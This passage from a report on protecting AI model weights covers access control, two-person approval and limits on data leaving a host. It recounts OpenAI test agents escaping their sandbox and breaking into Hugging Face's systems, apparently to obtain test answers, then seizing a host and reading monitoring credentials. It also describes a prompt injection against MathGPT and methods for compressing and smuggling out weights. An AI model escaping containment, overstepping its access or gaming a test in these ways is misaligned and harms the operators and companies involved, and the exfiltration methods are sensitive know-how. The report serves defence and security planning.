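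Other decoys also attracted a lot of traffic, although their figures measure different things. Kaspersky's *LLM raiders and how to repel them* describes a server that handled more than 113,000 requests in a month, 23 per cent of them aimed at AI systems. In the final week, attackers actively tried to hijack the model 175 times. TechRadar's *Hackers are going after top LLM services by cracking misconfigured proxies* reports more than 91,000 attack sessions between October 2025 and January 2026 on a decoy run by the security company GreyNoise. Owners of open servers have little time to discover their mistake. Pillar Security found that one operation, which resold access to other people's models, usually tried a server two to eight hours after public scanning had reached it.

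Other security companies have seen cases similar to the attack tool that Symantec caught. Between March and May 2026, Zenity Labs saw three separate operators use its decoys to run hacking tools or help with related work. Sysdig recorded a similar case on 12 June. These few cases, among hundreds of thousands of requests, show that criminals have started to use stolen models in this way, but not that it is common.

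### When the model can act on its host

A language model produces only text, so it can't open a file by itself. Many companies now connect their models to tools, which are programs that search the web, query a database or run code. The serving software checks the model's output for a request to use a tool, runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input. The tool runs with the permissions its owner has given it, so anyone who can influence the model's output may be able to use them.

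RAND gives the example of MathGPT, an application that used OpenAI's GPT-3 to turn users' questions into short programs and then ran them. An attacker carefully worded a question to make the model write a program that read the application's environment variables. These are settings available to a running program, and developers often keep passwords and API keys in them. The application was already allowed to run code, so the attacker did not need to break through a login page or steal an employee's password.

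An open server is more dangerous if it gives the model tools. SC Media's *Internet-exposed Ollama AI servers widespread* reports that 48 per cent of the exposed Ollama hosts offered tools, and quotes the researchers' warning that such a server "can execute privileged operations". A stranger could waste the owner's computing power on any exposed host and get the model to write something harmful. If the host offers tools, the stranger might also be able to read files or reach other machines on the owner's network.

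The usual protection is to run the tools on a separate machine or in a sandbox, a restricted environment that contains nothing valuable, so that the model's code can do little damage if it goes wrong. A sandbox works only if code cannot escape it, which became harder to guarantee in 2026 because some models had become skilled at finding software flaws.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, with some of their usual safeguards turned off. The test environment had no direct internet access, but the models could install software through an internal program that fetched it from outside. They found a previously unknown flaw in that program, used it to get out of the test environment, and then broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI (2026) said that all the evidence suggested the models were trying to obtain the test answers,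 which they had inferred might be there.

Hugging Face automatically processes datasets submitted by the public so that visitors can search and preview them. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the OpenAI agents supplied a dataset that made one of the company's machines run their code, then collected credentials and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. This was the same sort of weakness as in a pickle file, because the company's software treated an outsider's file as data but could end up running it.

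Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises a technical report in which OpenAI said that the agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and gained full control of at least one machine. The agents also obtained production credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

The damage to customers was much smaller. According to Hugging Face's timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seemed to be connected with the test. They also read some records about searches. The company reported no effect on other customer-facing models, datasets or software packages, and found no sign that anyone had tampered with public models.

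Both companies had reason to play down the harm, but Hugging Face reconstructed the agents' actions that it could recover, about 17,600 of them, from its own records and from logs on a machine the agents had used as a base. Nobody has reported that the agents copied a customer's private weights. However, they could run code on production servers and had working credentials, which is much of what someone would need to steal weights. The agents' narrow goal may have limited the loss as much as Hugging Face's defences did.

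In RAND's terms, the agents first exploited flaws in machine learning software, then abused stolen credentials in an ordinary way. The campaign was unusual because AI agents carried it out, quickly and persistently. RAND warned in 2024 that its feasibility scores could change substantially over time, and its scores for weaker attackers are now probably too low. An amateur who couldn't have planned such a campaign may be able to ask a model to run one, as the operators who contacted Symantec's decoy were trying to do.

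Axios reports that on 19 July, after the attack on Hugging Face had ended, agents in an OpenAI test environment also used a recently disclosed Linux flaw to take control of the machine hosting it. They then gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure and could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. Axios does not mention any copying of weights. But a company that tests a capable model on its own network puts a potential intruder inside the host. OpenAI had some warning of this on 27 June, when its monitoring flagged agents using an improvised message board to move through the network, and the staff on duty decided that they didn't need to stop the test.

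OpenAI later shut down the more capable of the two models involved in the Hugging Face attack. It encrypted that model, an internal research prototype, and barred its researchers from using it.

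## Deciding who and what may read the weights

The agents that broke into Hugging Face started on one machine and reached several clusters with credentials they found. How far an intruder gets depends largely on the permissions a company has granted, sometimes years earlier and to people who no longer need them. Computer scientists worked out the theory of permissions in the early 1970s, when many users began to share a single computer, and most of that theory applies unchanged to a file of weights.

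### The theory of permissions

In *Protection*, Lampson (1971) described permissions as a table called the access matrix. Each row stands for a context in which programs run, such as one user's account, and each column for something that needs protection, such as a file. Each cell lists what programs in that row's context may do to the thing in that column, for example read it or write to it. If the cell is empty, they have no access to it.

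Some permissions allow their holder to change the access table itself. In Lampson's scheme, the owner of a file can give others access to it, and some permissions carry a flag that lets the holder pass them on. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), asked how one could tell whether a user called O'Hara could reach a certain file by any route. Checking O'Hara's cell in the table isn't enough, because O'Hara may be able to change who has access, or to change who is allowed to make that change. Similarly, an engineer who can't open the weights but can edit the list of people who can is able to add themselves to it.

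Since most cells in the table are empty, systems store only the filled ones. They can keep a list with each file of who may use it, or give each program a set of tickets that it cannot forge. An access list makes it easy to find out who can read the weights. Tickets are convenient for programs, but it is harder to find everyone who holds one. The token that exposed 38 terabytes of Microsoft's data in 2023 was such a ticket.

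Some mechanism also has to enforce the table. Anderson (1972) called this mechanism a reference monitor in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force. It checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program. Anderson required that nobody can tamper with the monitor, that the system always uses it, and that it is small enough to test completely. A Honeywell operating system of the time failed the size requirement because it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions. The software on a modern AI server is far larger, so no company can be certain that its checks always work. Anderson's concept also depends on the system having identified its users correctly and on the machine being physically secure.

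Three of Saltzer and Schroeder's design principles matter most for weights. Complete mediation means checking every access, and Papernot applied it to a model's predictions as well as to the model itself. Least privilege gives each person and program only the permissions its job requires, which limits the damage from a mistake and leaves fewer programs to examine after a theft. Separation of privilege requires two keys to open something valuable, and the owner can give them to different people.

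Saltzer and Schroeder also recommended that systems refuse access unless a rule allows it. A mistake in such a rule usually locks out a legitimate user, who complains. A mistake in a system that allows everything except what a rule forbids may let an intruder in unnoticed. Ray's interface for submitting jobs allows access by default, which is more dangerous. Saltzer and Schroeder presented their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, so a company can break one if it has checked the consequences.

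### Authenticating people and programs

A correct table of access permissions doesn't protect the weights if an attacker can impersonate someone listed in it. Passwords are easy to steal, so many companies also require a short code from a text message or an app, but a fake login page can capture the code and pass it to the real site within seconds. RAND accepts such codes at the lowest of its five security levels and requires hardware security keys from the second level up.

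A hardware key is a small device containing a secret number that never leaves it. When an employee logs in, the site sends a random challenge, and the device signs it in a way that depends on the site's web address. A fake page has a different address, so the real site rejects any signature the fake page collects.

Malicious software on a laptop can still wait for the employee to log in and then use the open session. RAND therefore wants employees to use their hardware key every time they work with the weights, or whenever about a minute has passed since they last used it. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), which models the security of an AI laboratory, combines hardware keys with short sessions and location restrictions for the most powerful accounts.

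Programs need identities too, because the serving software reads the weights far more often than any person does. Developers have often put a password or API key in a program's settings, where it stays valid until somebody changes it. The attack on MathGPT targeted settings of this sort. A workload identity is safer. Because the platform starts the program, it can issue a signed credential that identifies the program and its machine and is valid for perhaps an hour. The program presents this credential to the storage service, which checks the signature and expiry time. The platform replaces each credential before it expires.

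Lampson's paper contains the idea behind this. In one of its examples, a program numbered 6389 sends a message of three numbers, and the recipient gets four because the system puts 6389 in front. The sender can't change that first number, so it can't pretend to be another program.

Short-lived credentials limit how long a thief can use a stolen one, but in an hour a thief could still copy 3.6 terabytes at one gigabyte a second, more than twice the size of Kimi K3. An intruder who controls the program itself can also keep requesting new credentials, because the program's identity shows only which program the platform started, not whether someone has taken it over since.

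### Roles and temporary permissions

Companies usually attach permissions to roles, such as researcher or database engineer, and then assign people to those roles. When someone changes jobs, an administrator changes that person's role instead of editing each permission. At RAND's lowest security level, a few broad roles such as engineering, human resources and IT are enough. Those roles are too broad for controlling access to weights, since "engineering" may include most of the company. Even at the second level, the whole development team that works on a model may have access to it.

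Time limits make a role less dangerous. Suppose an engineer needs to inspect a running model for 20 hours a year, during emergencies. If the permission is permanent, anyone who steals the engineer's credentials can use it in any of the year's 8,760 hours. If it is temporary, the engineer requests access when an emergency begins and loses it automatically a few hours later. An attacker can still wait for the next emergency or submit a false request, so somebody has to check whether the emergency is real.

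Withdrawing a permission is difficult. Saltzer and Schroeder pointed out that cutting off someone who is using a file may disrupt important work, but waiting for them to finish lets them keep reading data that the owner now wants to protect. Systems also save time by storing the results of earlier permission checks, and they have to delete these results when the permission changes. Withdrawing permission does not affect copies that people have already made, as with LLaMA.

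RAND recommends that the security team track what each person, device and program can use, and regularly remove permissions that are no longer needed. A later RAND list adds a central inventory of the models in use. Without one, a company may restrict the official file but leave an old checkpoint open to everybody.

### Encryption and key management

RAND's second level also requires companies to encrypt stored weights and keep the keys in a key management system, a separate and closely guarded service. Typically, the company encrypts the weights with one key and then encrypts that key with a master key that never leaves the service. The company can store the encrypted key next to the weights because only the service can decrypt it.

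When a server needs to load the model, its loading program proves its identity to the key service and requests the key. The service checks whether this program may load this model, records the request, decrypts the key and sends it back over a secure connection. The program then decrypts the weights into memory.

This is a form of separation of privilege. An administrator who manages the disks can copy the encrypted file but can't get the key, and one who manages the keys need not have access to the disks. The company can also make forgotten backups unreadable by destroying the key, as long as nobody has kept a copy of it. But if it destroys or loses the key by accident, it loses the model. At its highest security level, RAND forbids any backup method of recovering keys, which gives thieves one less target but means that a lost key can't be recovered.

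None of this protects the decrypted weights in a running server's memory, unless the hardware also encrypts data in use.

### Approval by two people, and logs

Some actions are too dangerous for one person to take alone. At RAND's third level, several people must approve each complete copy of the weights, even for a routine purpose such as opening a new data centre. One of them must be a senior executive, for example the head of information security, and the approval covers a fixed number of copies. According to Saltzer and Schroeder, when a lock needs two keys and different people hold them, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to compromise the information.

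The computer should enforce the two-person rule, because a written policy alone won't stop a thief. It should show the second person exactly what the first wants to do, prevent people from approving their own requests, and cancel the approval if anyone changes the request afterwards. Requests for approval should also be rare, because someone who receives a hundred a day will soon approve them without reading them.

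Logs record what people did with their permissions. RAND wants companies to record every sensitive interaction in a system that allows new entries but no changes to old ones, so that an intruder with administrator's rights can't delete the evidence. From the third level up, staff also review the records and software looks for unusual behaviour.

Saltzer and Schroeder were sceptical about using records in place of prevention, partly because a clever attacker can remove the traces. In their example, an army that knows the enemy has its plan can make a new one, and the stolen plan becomes worthless. A company can't make a stolen model worthless in this way. A log of the theft can help find the thief, but a log of the preparations is more valuable because the company may still have time to act. Someone on duty must also act on the log, which did not happen when OpenAI's monitoring flagged its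 agents in June.

### A worked example

Suppose a company serves a language model on rented machines. It has grown quickly and has given everyone broad permissions to avoid delays. An agent tool, which lets an AI model run commands for a researcher, uses the researcher's own account. The cloud administrator works for the firm that owns the machines. The company's access matrix might look like this:

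| | Stored weights | Key | Running memory | API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | Read | Use | Read | Query |
| On-call engineer | Read, replace | Use | Read | Query |
| Serving process | Read | Use | Read, write | Answer |
| Agent tool | Read | Use | Read | Query |
| Cloud administrator | Read, replace | Use | Read | Query |

There are two ways to get readable weights from this system. One is to read the stored file and use the key, and the other is to read the memory of a running server. Every row allows both. The company can empty 11 of the 20 cells:

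| | Stored weights | Key | Running memory | API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | – | – | – | Query |
| On-call engineer | – | – | – | Query |
| Serving process | Read | Use | Read, write | Answer |
| Agent tool | – | – | – | Query |
| Cloud administrator | Read encrypted file | – | Read | – |

Most researchers can do their work by querying the model, and those who need more can use the special interfaces described below. The on-call engineer can restart a server or return to an earlier approved version without opening the weights. If an emergency requires inspecting the memory, the engineer can get temporary permission with a colleague's approval. The agent tool gets its own identity, so an outsider who manipulates it no longer gains all of the researcher's permissions.

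The cloud administrator can still move, copy and delete the encrypted file, which is part of running a storage service. The company withholds the key by keeping the key service outside the administrator's control. But whoever controls an ordinary machine can also read its memory, including any decrypted weights, and blocking that access requires confidential computing.

The service stops if the serving process loses permission to read the weights. A separate loading program could use the decryption key on its behalf, as in Anthropic's design, but the decrypted weights would still be in memory while the model runs. A flaw in the serving software, like those Wiz found in Triton, could therefore expose the weights however carefully the company controls staff access.

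The second table also leaves out an indirect route to the weights. An on-call engineer who can install new serving software could install a version that sends the weights elsewhere, even without permission to read them. To prevent this, the company needs a second person to approve changes to that software and machines that run only approved versions. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a proposed standard for RAND's highest security level, has such a rule for every system that handles the weights directly.

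### How many people should have access

The formula for the risk from many recipients, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, also applies to a company's own staff. Here n is the number of people who could copy the weights alone, and p is the chance that an attacker corrupts a given person or takes over their account within a year. If p is 0.1 per cent and each case is independent, the chance of at least one compromise in a year is 63 per cent with 1,000 people and 4.9 per cent with 50.

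Now suppose that copying the weights takes any two of the 50. The attacker fails if nobody is compromised, or if exactly one person is, so the chance of success is

1 − (1 − p)⁵⁰ − 50p(1 − p)⁴⁹ ≈ 0.12 per cent.

Fifty people form 1,225 pairs, and the chance that both members of a given pair are compromised is one in a million. Requiring a second approval therefore reduces the risk by a factor of about forty, more than cutting the number of people from 1,000 to 50 does.

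Nobody knows the value of p, the chance that any one person with access is compromised. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025, so there are no recorded thefts from which to estimate it. If p were 1 per cent, giving 50 people access would create a 39 per cent chance of a compromise, and requiring two-person approval would reduce that to 8.9 per cent. The calculation is more useful for comparing access arrangements than for predicting thefts.

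It also assumes that one compromise doesn't make another more likely, which is often false. Suppose three administrators can each replace any employee's hardware key. An attacker who controls one administrator could register new keys for two employees, then use one account to request a copy and the other to approve it. The chance that at least one of the three administrators is compromised is 0.3 per cent, which raises the total from 0.12 to about 0.42 per cent. Most of the risk then comes from three people who may not be listed as having access to the weights.

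Phishing can compromise several people at once. RAND cites Operation Aurora, in which attackers used targeted phishing to steal trade secrets from Google and other leading American companies. If a skilled campaign has a 1 per cent chance each year of reaching all 50 employees, and each employee has a 10 per cent chance of falling for it, each employee's annual risk is 0.1 per cent. But if the campaign happens, it will almost certainly catch at least two of them.

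| What it takes to copy the weights | Chance in a year |
|---|---|
| Any one of 1,000 people | 63% |
| Any one of 50 people | 4.9% |
| Any two of 50 people | 0.12% |
| Any two of 50 people, or one of three administrators | 0.42% |
| Any two of 50 people, when one phishing campaign reaches them all | 0.97% |

The common campaign makes two-person approval about eight times less effective. But it also lowers the chance that at least one person is compromised, from 4.9 per cent to about 1 per cent, because the failures happen together. A company that counted only its individual incidents might think it had become safer.

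Saltzer and Schroeder advised designers to minimise the mechanisms that all users share and depend on. This conflicts with the usual advice that employees log in to everything through one system, which RAND recommends even at its lowest security level because it leaves fewer entry points to defend. Both are sensible, and a company can use one login system for ordinary work and ensure that no single administrator of that system can replace the keys of the people who approve copies of the weights.

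RAND's experts disagreed strongly about how many people should have access. Some said weights could not be secure unless the number fell to the "low tens", while others thought such a cut unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. The calculation supports the first group only if each person can copy the weights alone. If copying them takes more than one person's approval, the number of people with access matters less than whether the approvals are really independent.

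### Insiders

A computer can't easily distinguish outsiders who steal an account from employees who abuse their own. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that the biggest complication in a shared system is that the intruder may be an otherwise legitimate user. RAND's second level isn't meant to stop insiders, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks to a company at that level. The third level is meant to stop them, and its measures also help against outsiders who pose as employees.

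RAND describes several ways to recruit an insider. An attacker can bribe employees or appeal to their beliefs. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for Moscow, said he had done it for money, whereas Cuba recruited Ana Montes, who worked in American intelligence, because she opposed US policy in Central America. Attackers can also threaten employees or their families. They may create the threat themselves by persuading someone to copy a file as a harmless favour, then revealing how serious it was and demanding more. A state can also train someone to apply for a sensitive job, perhaps years before it has chosen a particular company to target.

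Background checks at hiring do little against threats that begin later, and an attacker placing a trained candidate may choose one with a clean past. The value of p is also not fixed for any one employee, because a determined attacker can find out who has access and target the person who seems easiest to influence. Two-person approval makes this harder because the attacker must attempt a second recruitment, which doubles the chance that somebody reports it. But a state that can place one employee may be able to place another, so two-person approval is weaker against states than the table suggests.

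RAND therefore adds measures aimed at employees. At the third security level, the company runs a programme to detect insider threats and tells employees that it monitors how they use the weights, which may deter some of them from misuse. At the fourth, it also occasionally tests employees' integrity, though people who feel under suspicion may be less willing to report mistakes.

Companies now have to consider AI agents as well. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes treating an AI system as an untrusted insider, and restricting and monitoring its access accordingly. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* models a laboratory where coding agents can read the code of their own safeguards and could try to change it, and where the deployed model's access to internal resources may grow over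 time. After the events at OpenAI in July 2026, this is a practical concern. Each agent should have its own row in the matrix, and it should not be able to approve its own requests or another agent's.

### Working with a model without copying it

The best way to reduce the number of people who can copy a model is to let them work with it without being able to copy it. In 1971 Lampson imagined a customer buying the services of a program that "he can only call, but not read". Saltzer and Schroeder described a protected subsystem, a set of programs that has sole access to some data and lets others use it only through fixed operations. For example, a user might be able to ask for the average salary in a file but not for any one person's salary.

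An API is a protected subsystem for customers, and RAND's third level extends the idea to employees. Even those authorised to work on the weights use them only through an interface that makes copying difficult, and nobody can read them directly. RAND suggests three ways to do this.

A small set of functions that the security team has examined can let people use a model while its weights stay on the server. For ordinary use, one function accepts text and returns the model's answer. RAND proposes two more for researchers who need to train the model further. The first accepts the numbers that represent a piece of text and returns the results of the model's final layer. The researcher works out how those results should change, and the second function passes this information backwards through the model and returns the corresponding changes for the input.

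Small mistakes in such functions can be disastrous. Even a function that returns only one weight is dangerous, because a program can call it repeatedly. At a million calls a second, the program would copy a trillion weights in less than twelve days. The security team therefore has to consider what someone could learn from millions of calls as well as from one. RAND also warns against letting researchers choose any formula for scoring the model's errors, because an engineer could design one whose results reveal the weights.

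Alternatively, researchers can run any code they like on a machine that limits how much data it sends out. This is more flexible, and its safety depends on setting the limit correctly.

The third possibility is an isolated room. Engineers can do anything with the weights there, but the computers have no outside connections, and guards stop anyone from bringing in or taking out a storage device. People could still leave with what they remember or write down, which would be a tiny part of a large model. RAND considers this promising for the most flexible work, although it costs more and is hard to extend to many people.

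*SL5 Standard for AI Security* applies a similar separation to whole systems, keeping the model in isolated networks called weight enclaves, each inside a single building. Training, inference and research into the model's inner workings happen there because they need the weights. Everything else stays outside and reaches the model through an API.

All these interfaces depend on the software and hardware beneath them. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, says that even advanced hardware isolation relies on dozens of components, any one of which could expose the weights if an attacker compromised it. It proposes using dedicated hardware to hold the weights instead. Such hardware would be closer to Anderson's reference monitor, which has to be small enough to test completely, but building it is still a research goal.

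### Google DeepMind's account and the cost to researchers

Shah and colleagues describe Google DeepMind's approach. They acknowledge that many people end up with access to a large model's weights because many teams help build it. The first defence is least privilege, which means that only those who need access get it, and only for as long as they need it. This applies to buildings and computer clusters as well as software. Everyone also has to prove their identity with more than one factor, such as a password and a security key.

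A dedicated team continuously monitors who can access each part of the model's infrastructure and how they use it. It looks for permissions it can remove and unusual behaviour that might be an early sign of an attack. Programs that use the model are supposed to go through a narrow API. Shah and colleagues also want to limit how many people can access the weights on their own, which they say requires interfaces that support ordinary machine learning work.

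The paper's account closely matches the theory of the 1970s, and it is useful evidence that a leading company thinks about weights in these terms. It is weaker evidence of how secure the company is, because it mixes descriptions of current practice with plans and doesn't give the number of people who can still copy a model acting alone.

Shah and colleagues write that security measures for weights are often expensive and can slow development or rule out beneficial uses, so they want to test how dangerous a model is before imposing the strictest ones. For instance, running training inside protected hardware makes it harder for engineers to find and fix mistakes. RAND's experts argued most about the measures that would hurt productivity and collaboration.

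Approval delays are easy to underestimate. A researcher who needs four approvals a day and waits half an hour for each may lose two hours, and an experiment that fails overnight may have to wait until an approver wakes up. Good interfaces reduce these delays because they let researchers do most of their work without approval. RAND thinks they could ease much of the conflict between security and productivity, though a company has to build them before it removes the old permissions.

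A slow access system can also make the weights less secure. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted protection to be so easy to use that people apply it correctly out of habit. If the approved route takes a day and an unofficial copy takes a minute, some researchers may make the copy, which would have none of the official route's approvals, logs or key checks. At its second security level, RAND wants companies either to prevent such copies or to search their networks for them regularly.

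## Limiting how much data can leave the host

To steal a model, a researcher or intruder who can read its weights must move them off the company's network to a machine that the company doesn't control. This step is called exfiltration, and a company can defend against it even after its access controls have failed. The defence works better for large models than for most secrets because a thief has to move much more data.

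### The confinement problem

The theory goes back to Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), which considers a customer who gives confidential data to a program that belongs to somebody else. The operating system can stop the program from reading the customer's other files, but the program needs the data it received and may secretly pass it to its owner. The customer can complain about a wrong answer but will usually see no sign of a leak. Lampson called the task of preventing such leaks the confinement problem.

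For a deployed model, the company is the customer, the weights are the confidential data and the serving software is the program. The software must be able to read the weights, so if an attacker takes it over, the company can only try to confine it.

Lampson sorted leaks into three kinds. A program can write data somewhere that its owner can read later, such as a temporary file. It can misuse a legitimate channel, such as by encoding a few bits in the amount of the bill it sends. Or it can use a covert channel, which is something that nobody intended to carry information. A program might alternate between heavy calculation and heavy disk use, so that another program on the same machine can detect the changes in speed and read them as ones and zeros. Such a channel is slow and noisy, but a suitable code can get the message through as long as the effect is not zero. Engineers now usually count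 hidden uses of storage as covert channels too. In a language model service, the answers are a legitimate channel and their timing is a possible covert one.

Forbidding a confined program to call any other program would stop the leaks, but Lampson thought this quite impractical. A milder rule lets the customer decide in advance everything the program puts into its legitimate and covert channels. The system enforces that decision, if necessary by slowing the program down or adding pointless disk activity to hide its behaviour. Since enforcement may take a lot of resources, Lampson suggested limiting how much the channels can carry as a less demanding alternative for customers who can accept some leakage.

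That compromise would be useless for a password but suits a large model. RAND doubts that a thief could do much with 1 per cent of a model's weights, though it warns that this could change.

### Why size helps the defender

The time needed to move a file is its size in bits divided by the speed of the connection. One terabyte is eight trillion bits.

| Outbound speed | Time to move one terabyte |
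|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 9 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 3 months |
| 100 kilobits per second | 2.5 years |
| 100 bits per second | 2,500 years |

Data centres need fast connections, but at 10 gigabits per second the theft could be over before anyone on duty had read the first alert. At 10 megabits per second, the company would have more than a week to stop the theft. At 100 kilobits per second, the theft would take two and a half years, and by then the stolen model would probably be worse than what anyone could download free. The speed in the last row is roughly that at which a person can read, according to RAND, and a covert channel that slow is little threat to a large model.

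A slow transfer also gives the defender more chances to notice it. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) assumes a fixed chance p of detection each day, so a thief who needs T days succeeds with probability (1 − p)ᵀ. If p is 5 per cent, a nine-day theft succeeds 63 per cent of the time and a three-month theft about 1 per cent. In reality p isn't fixed, because an intruder who has gone unnoticed for two months may have found a route that nobody is watching.

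*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) points out that an inference server mostly multiplies matrices and sends text, so unusual traffic should be easier to recognise there than on an office network. But customers expect to make an enormous number of requests each day, so a thief could hide stolen data in a large volume of ordinary traffic.

### What weakens the defence

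Thieves can shrink the weights further than ordinary quantisation does. A company that compresses a model for its own use needs the result to run fast, but a thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it later. Brown and colleagues replaced groups of weights with the closest match from a short list, then retrained the restored model on about 0.01 per cent as much text as the original training used. They compressed Qwen2-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, to 1.15 bits per weight and lost only 1.6 per cent in accuracy on a general knowledge test. Random weights retrained in the same way did no better than guessing, so the model's knowledge must have survived in the compressed weights.

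At one bit per weight, a model with a trillion parameters takes up 125 GB. At that size, the nine days in the table become 28 hours, and the two and a half years become four months.

The evidence for large models is thinner. A version with seven billion parameters, compressed to about 1.5 bits per weight and retrained far less, answered 48.5 per cent of the test's questions correctly, where guessing would get 25. A standard method scored 34 per cent, so this is an improvement, but the copy is not impressive. Brown and colleagues suggest that a Llama model with 70 billion parameters might shrink 160-fold, but they base this on how closely the compressed numbers matched the originals, not on a test of the restored model's answers. Their ratios also start from 16 bits per weight, whereas Kimi K3 already uses about 4.5, so compressing it to 1.15 would shrink it only by a factor of four. Even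 so, a defender who plans around the size of the file on disk will overestimate how long a theft takes.

RAND adds that an attacker may need only part of a model. In a mixture of experts, a quarter of the weights might provide dangerous abilities. RAND therefore advises companies to assume that a model's effective size is at most a tenth of its actual size.

A thief can also use several routes at once. If ten servers hold the weights of a one-terabyte model and each can send 10 megabits per second, a thief who controls all ten can take a different tenth from each and finish in 22 hours. Separate limits on each server, building or user account are therefore not enough unless the company also limits their total. RAND's own examples show how separate limits can add up to far more than the intended total. For researchers who need to run any code they like on the weights, RAND suggests a total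 output below 1 per cent of the model's size per year. It also suggests that each researcher might get a quota of 1 GB a month, with perhaps 50 accounts. Together, those quotas would allow 600 GB a year, or 60 per cent of a one-terabyte model.

Network limits don't stop someone from copying data to removable media. Copying a terabyte to a portable drive at one gigabyte a second takes about 17 minutes. Brown and colleagues exclude this route by assuming that the thief has no physical access, which is reasonable for a remote hacker but not for a technician in the data centre. RAND recommends that companies at its fourth security level remove USB ports or fill them with glue, take out antennas and speakers, and ban phones and laptops from the area around the machines.

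### The traffic a service has to send

The route that customers use is the hardest to close. A service that produces 100 billion tokens a day, at four bytes each, has to send 400 GB a day, or an average of 37 megabits per second, plus any pictures or sound. In practice, a limit on total output has to be much higher than this average, because peak demand is several times greater.

A thief who used the whole allowance could take a terabyte in two and a half days, but customers would get nothing and would complain. Taking only 1 per cent of the traffic, or 4 GB a day, would take 250 days, or a month if the weights were compressed to 125 GB. The total would look normal throughout, so a limit on total output alone cannot stop this slower theft.

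Limiting how much output each customer can receive helps somewhat. An account that can receive 100 tokens a second gets about 35 MB a day and would need 79 years to collect a terabyte, but a thousand such accounts would need only a month. RAND therefore wants companies to look for unusual patterns across all users as well as within each account, including long connections and more output than a person could read.

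A careful attacker would try to make the stolen data look like ordinary answers, which reduces how much each answer can carry. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* considers an attacker who completely controls the inference server, and proposes checking that server's work, which has to be done on a machine the attacker doesn't control. The proposal assumes that data can leave only through the answers, and doesn't cover leaks through timing signals or a developer's laptop, or theft of the hardware. It would strengthen a system that had already closed those other routes.

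### From allowlists to bandwidth caps

The simplest measure is an outbound allowlist, a firewall rule that lets a server contact only the destinations on a list. An inference server might need to reach only the API server, the key service and the system that collects logs. This follows Saltzer and Schroeder's advice to refuse access by default, and it blocks a thief's easiest option, sending the model file straight to a computer on the internet.

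An allowlist fails if someone can use an approved destination to pass data on. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from their test environment through such a destination, the internal program that fetched software for them. An approved cloud storage service has a similar weakness if a thief can open an account there. Engineers can check whether the allowlist is too permissive by trying to send a harmless file out through each approved destination.

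A bandwidth cap limits how much data can leave a system, regardless of where the data is going. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes such controls around the systems that hold the company's model weights. The company introduced them in May 2025 with more than 100 other new security measures. It regarded most of those measures as established practice, but called the bandwidth controls more experimental and "preliminary".

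Anthropic said that building the controls had forced it to find out how data was leaving its systems, which helped it detect and respond to attacks. This benefit comes early because a company has to know its normal traffic before it can set a sensible limit. The main benefit was still to come, as Anthropic expected the limits to become low enough "over time" that a thief would struggle to remove the weights before someone noticed, even after breaking into much of the company. It published no figures, so outsiders can't calculate how long a theft would have taken.

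This kind of cap works only if all outbound traffic passes through it and somebody acts on the alerts. Exceptions are a likely weakness, since a team with an urgent transfer will ask for one and may keep it afterwards. Anthropic listed reducing exceptions to its controls among its remaining tasks. The security standard those controls were meant to meet did not cover the most capable attackers, including states that specifically target the company and insiders who can get access to systems that process the weights. A growing list of exceptions would suggest that a cap was failing, as would a large test transfer that nobody questioned.

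### Limits built into the hardware

An intruder with administrator's rights may be able to switch off a limit that exists only in software. At its fourth security level, RAND therefore calls for hardware to enforce the limit, such as a cable that cannot carry data faster than the limit allows. The limit applies to the combined traffic of every connection out of the protected area. Requests and answers must also pass through simple, specialised equipment that cannot run an attacker's programs. RAND suspected in 2024 that ordinary cloud services could not provide this setup.

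RAND gives 5 per cent of the weights per year as an example of a limit, but says that setting the right figure needs more research. For a one-terabyte model, 5 per cent is 50 GB. RAND also advises companies to assume that a model's effective size is only a tenth of its actual size, in which case 50 GB would be half of the effective size. The limit applies to each protected area separately, and a company may have several. A thief who controlled twenty of them could take a different 5 per cent of the model from each, and so take the whole model within a year.

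The same limit is far too strict for a popular service. Fifty gigabytes a year allows about 400 tokens a second, while the service in the example above produces more than a million. The company would have to divide the work among nearly 3,000 separately limited copies, and the total output would be as large as before. RAND's experts disagreed strongly about output limits. Some considered them extremely useful and easy to work within, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. These figures suggest that the first group is right about a research system with modest outputs and the second about a public chatbot.

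RAND also recommends testing the barrier from the inside. Engineers place a program in the protected area that keeps trying to copy itself and contact a computer on the internet, and a team searches for routes the program would miss. If either succeeds, the company has found a connection that its limit doesn't cover. Repeated failure is encouraging but less conclusive, because a state may know of routes the testers don't.

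### Weight enclaves

The weight enclaves in the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* take the same approach further. They sit inside a larger network that has no connection to the outside world, and hardware limits how fast data can pass from each enclave to the rest of that network. A thief would have to get the weights through that slow connection and then out of the isolated network. The hardware limit is supposed to hold even if all attempts to detect the theft fail.

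According to the draft, a limit on outbound data works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that need to leave the enclave. If it isn't, the company needs other controls. The draft gives no figure for the limit and leaves each company to calculate one from the size of its model and the attackers it expects.

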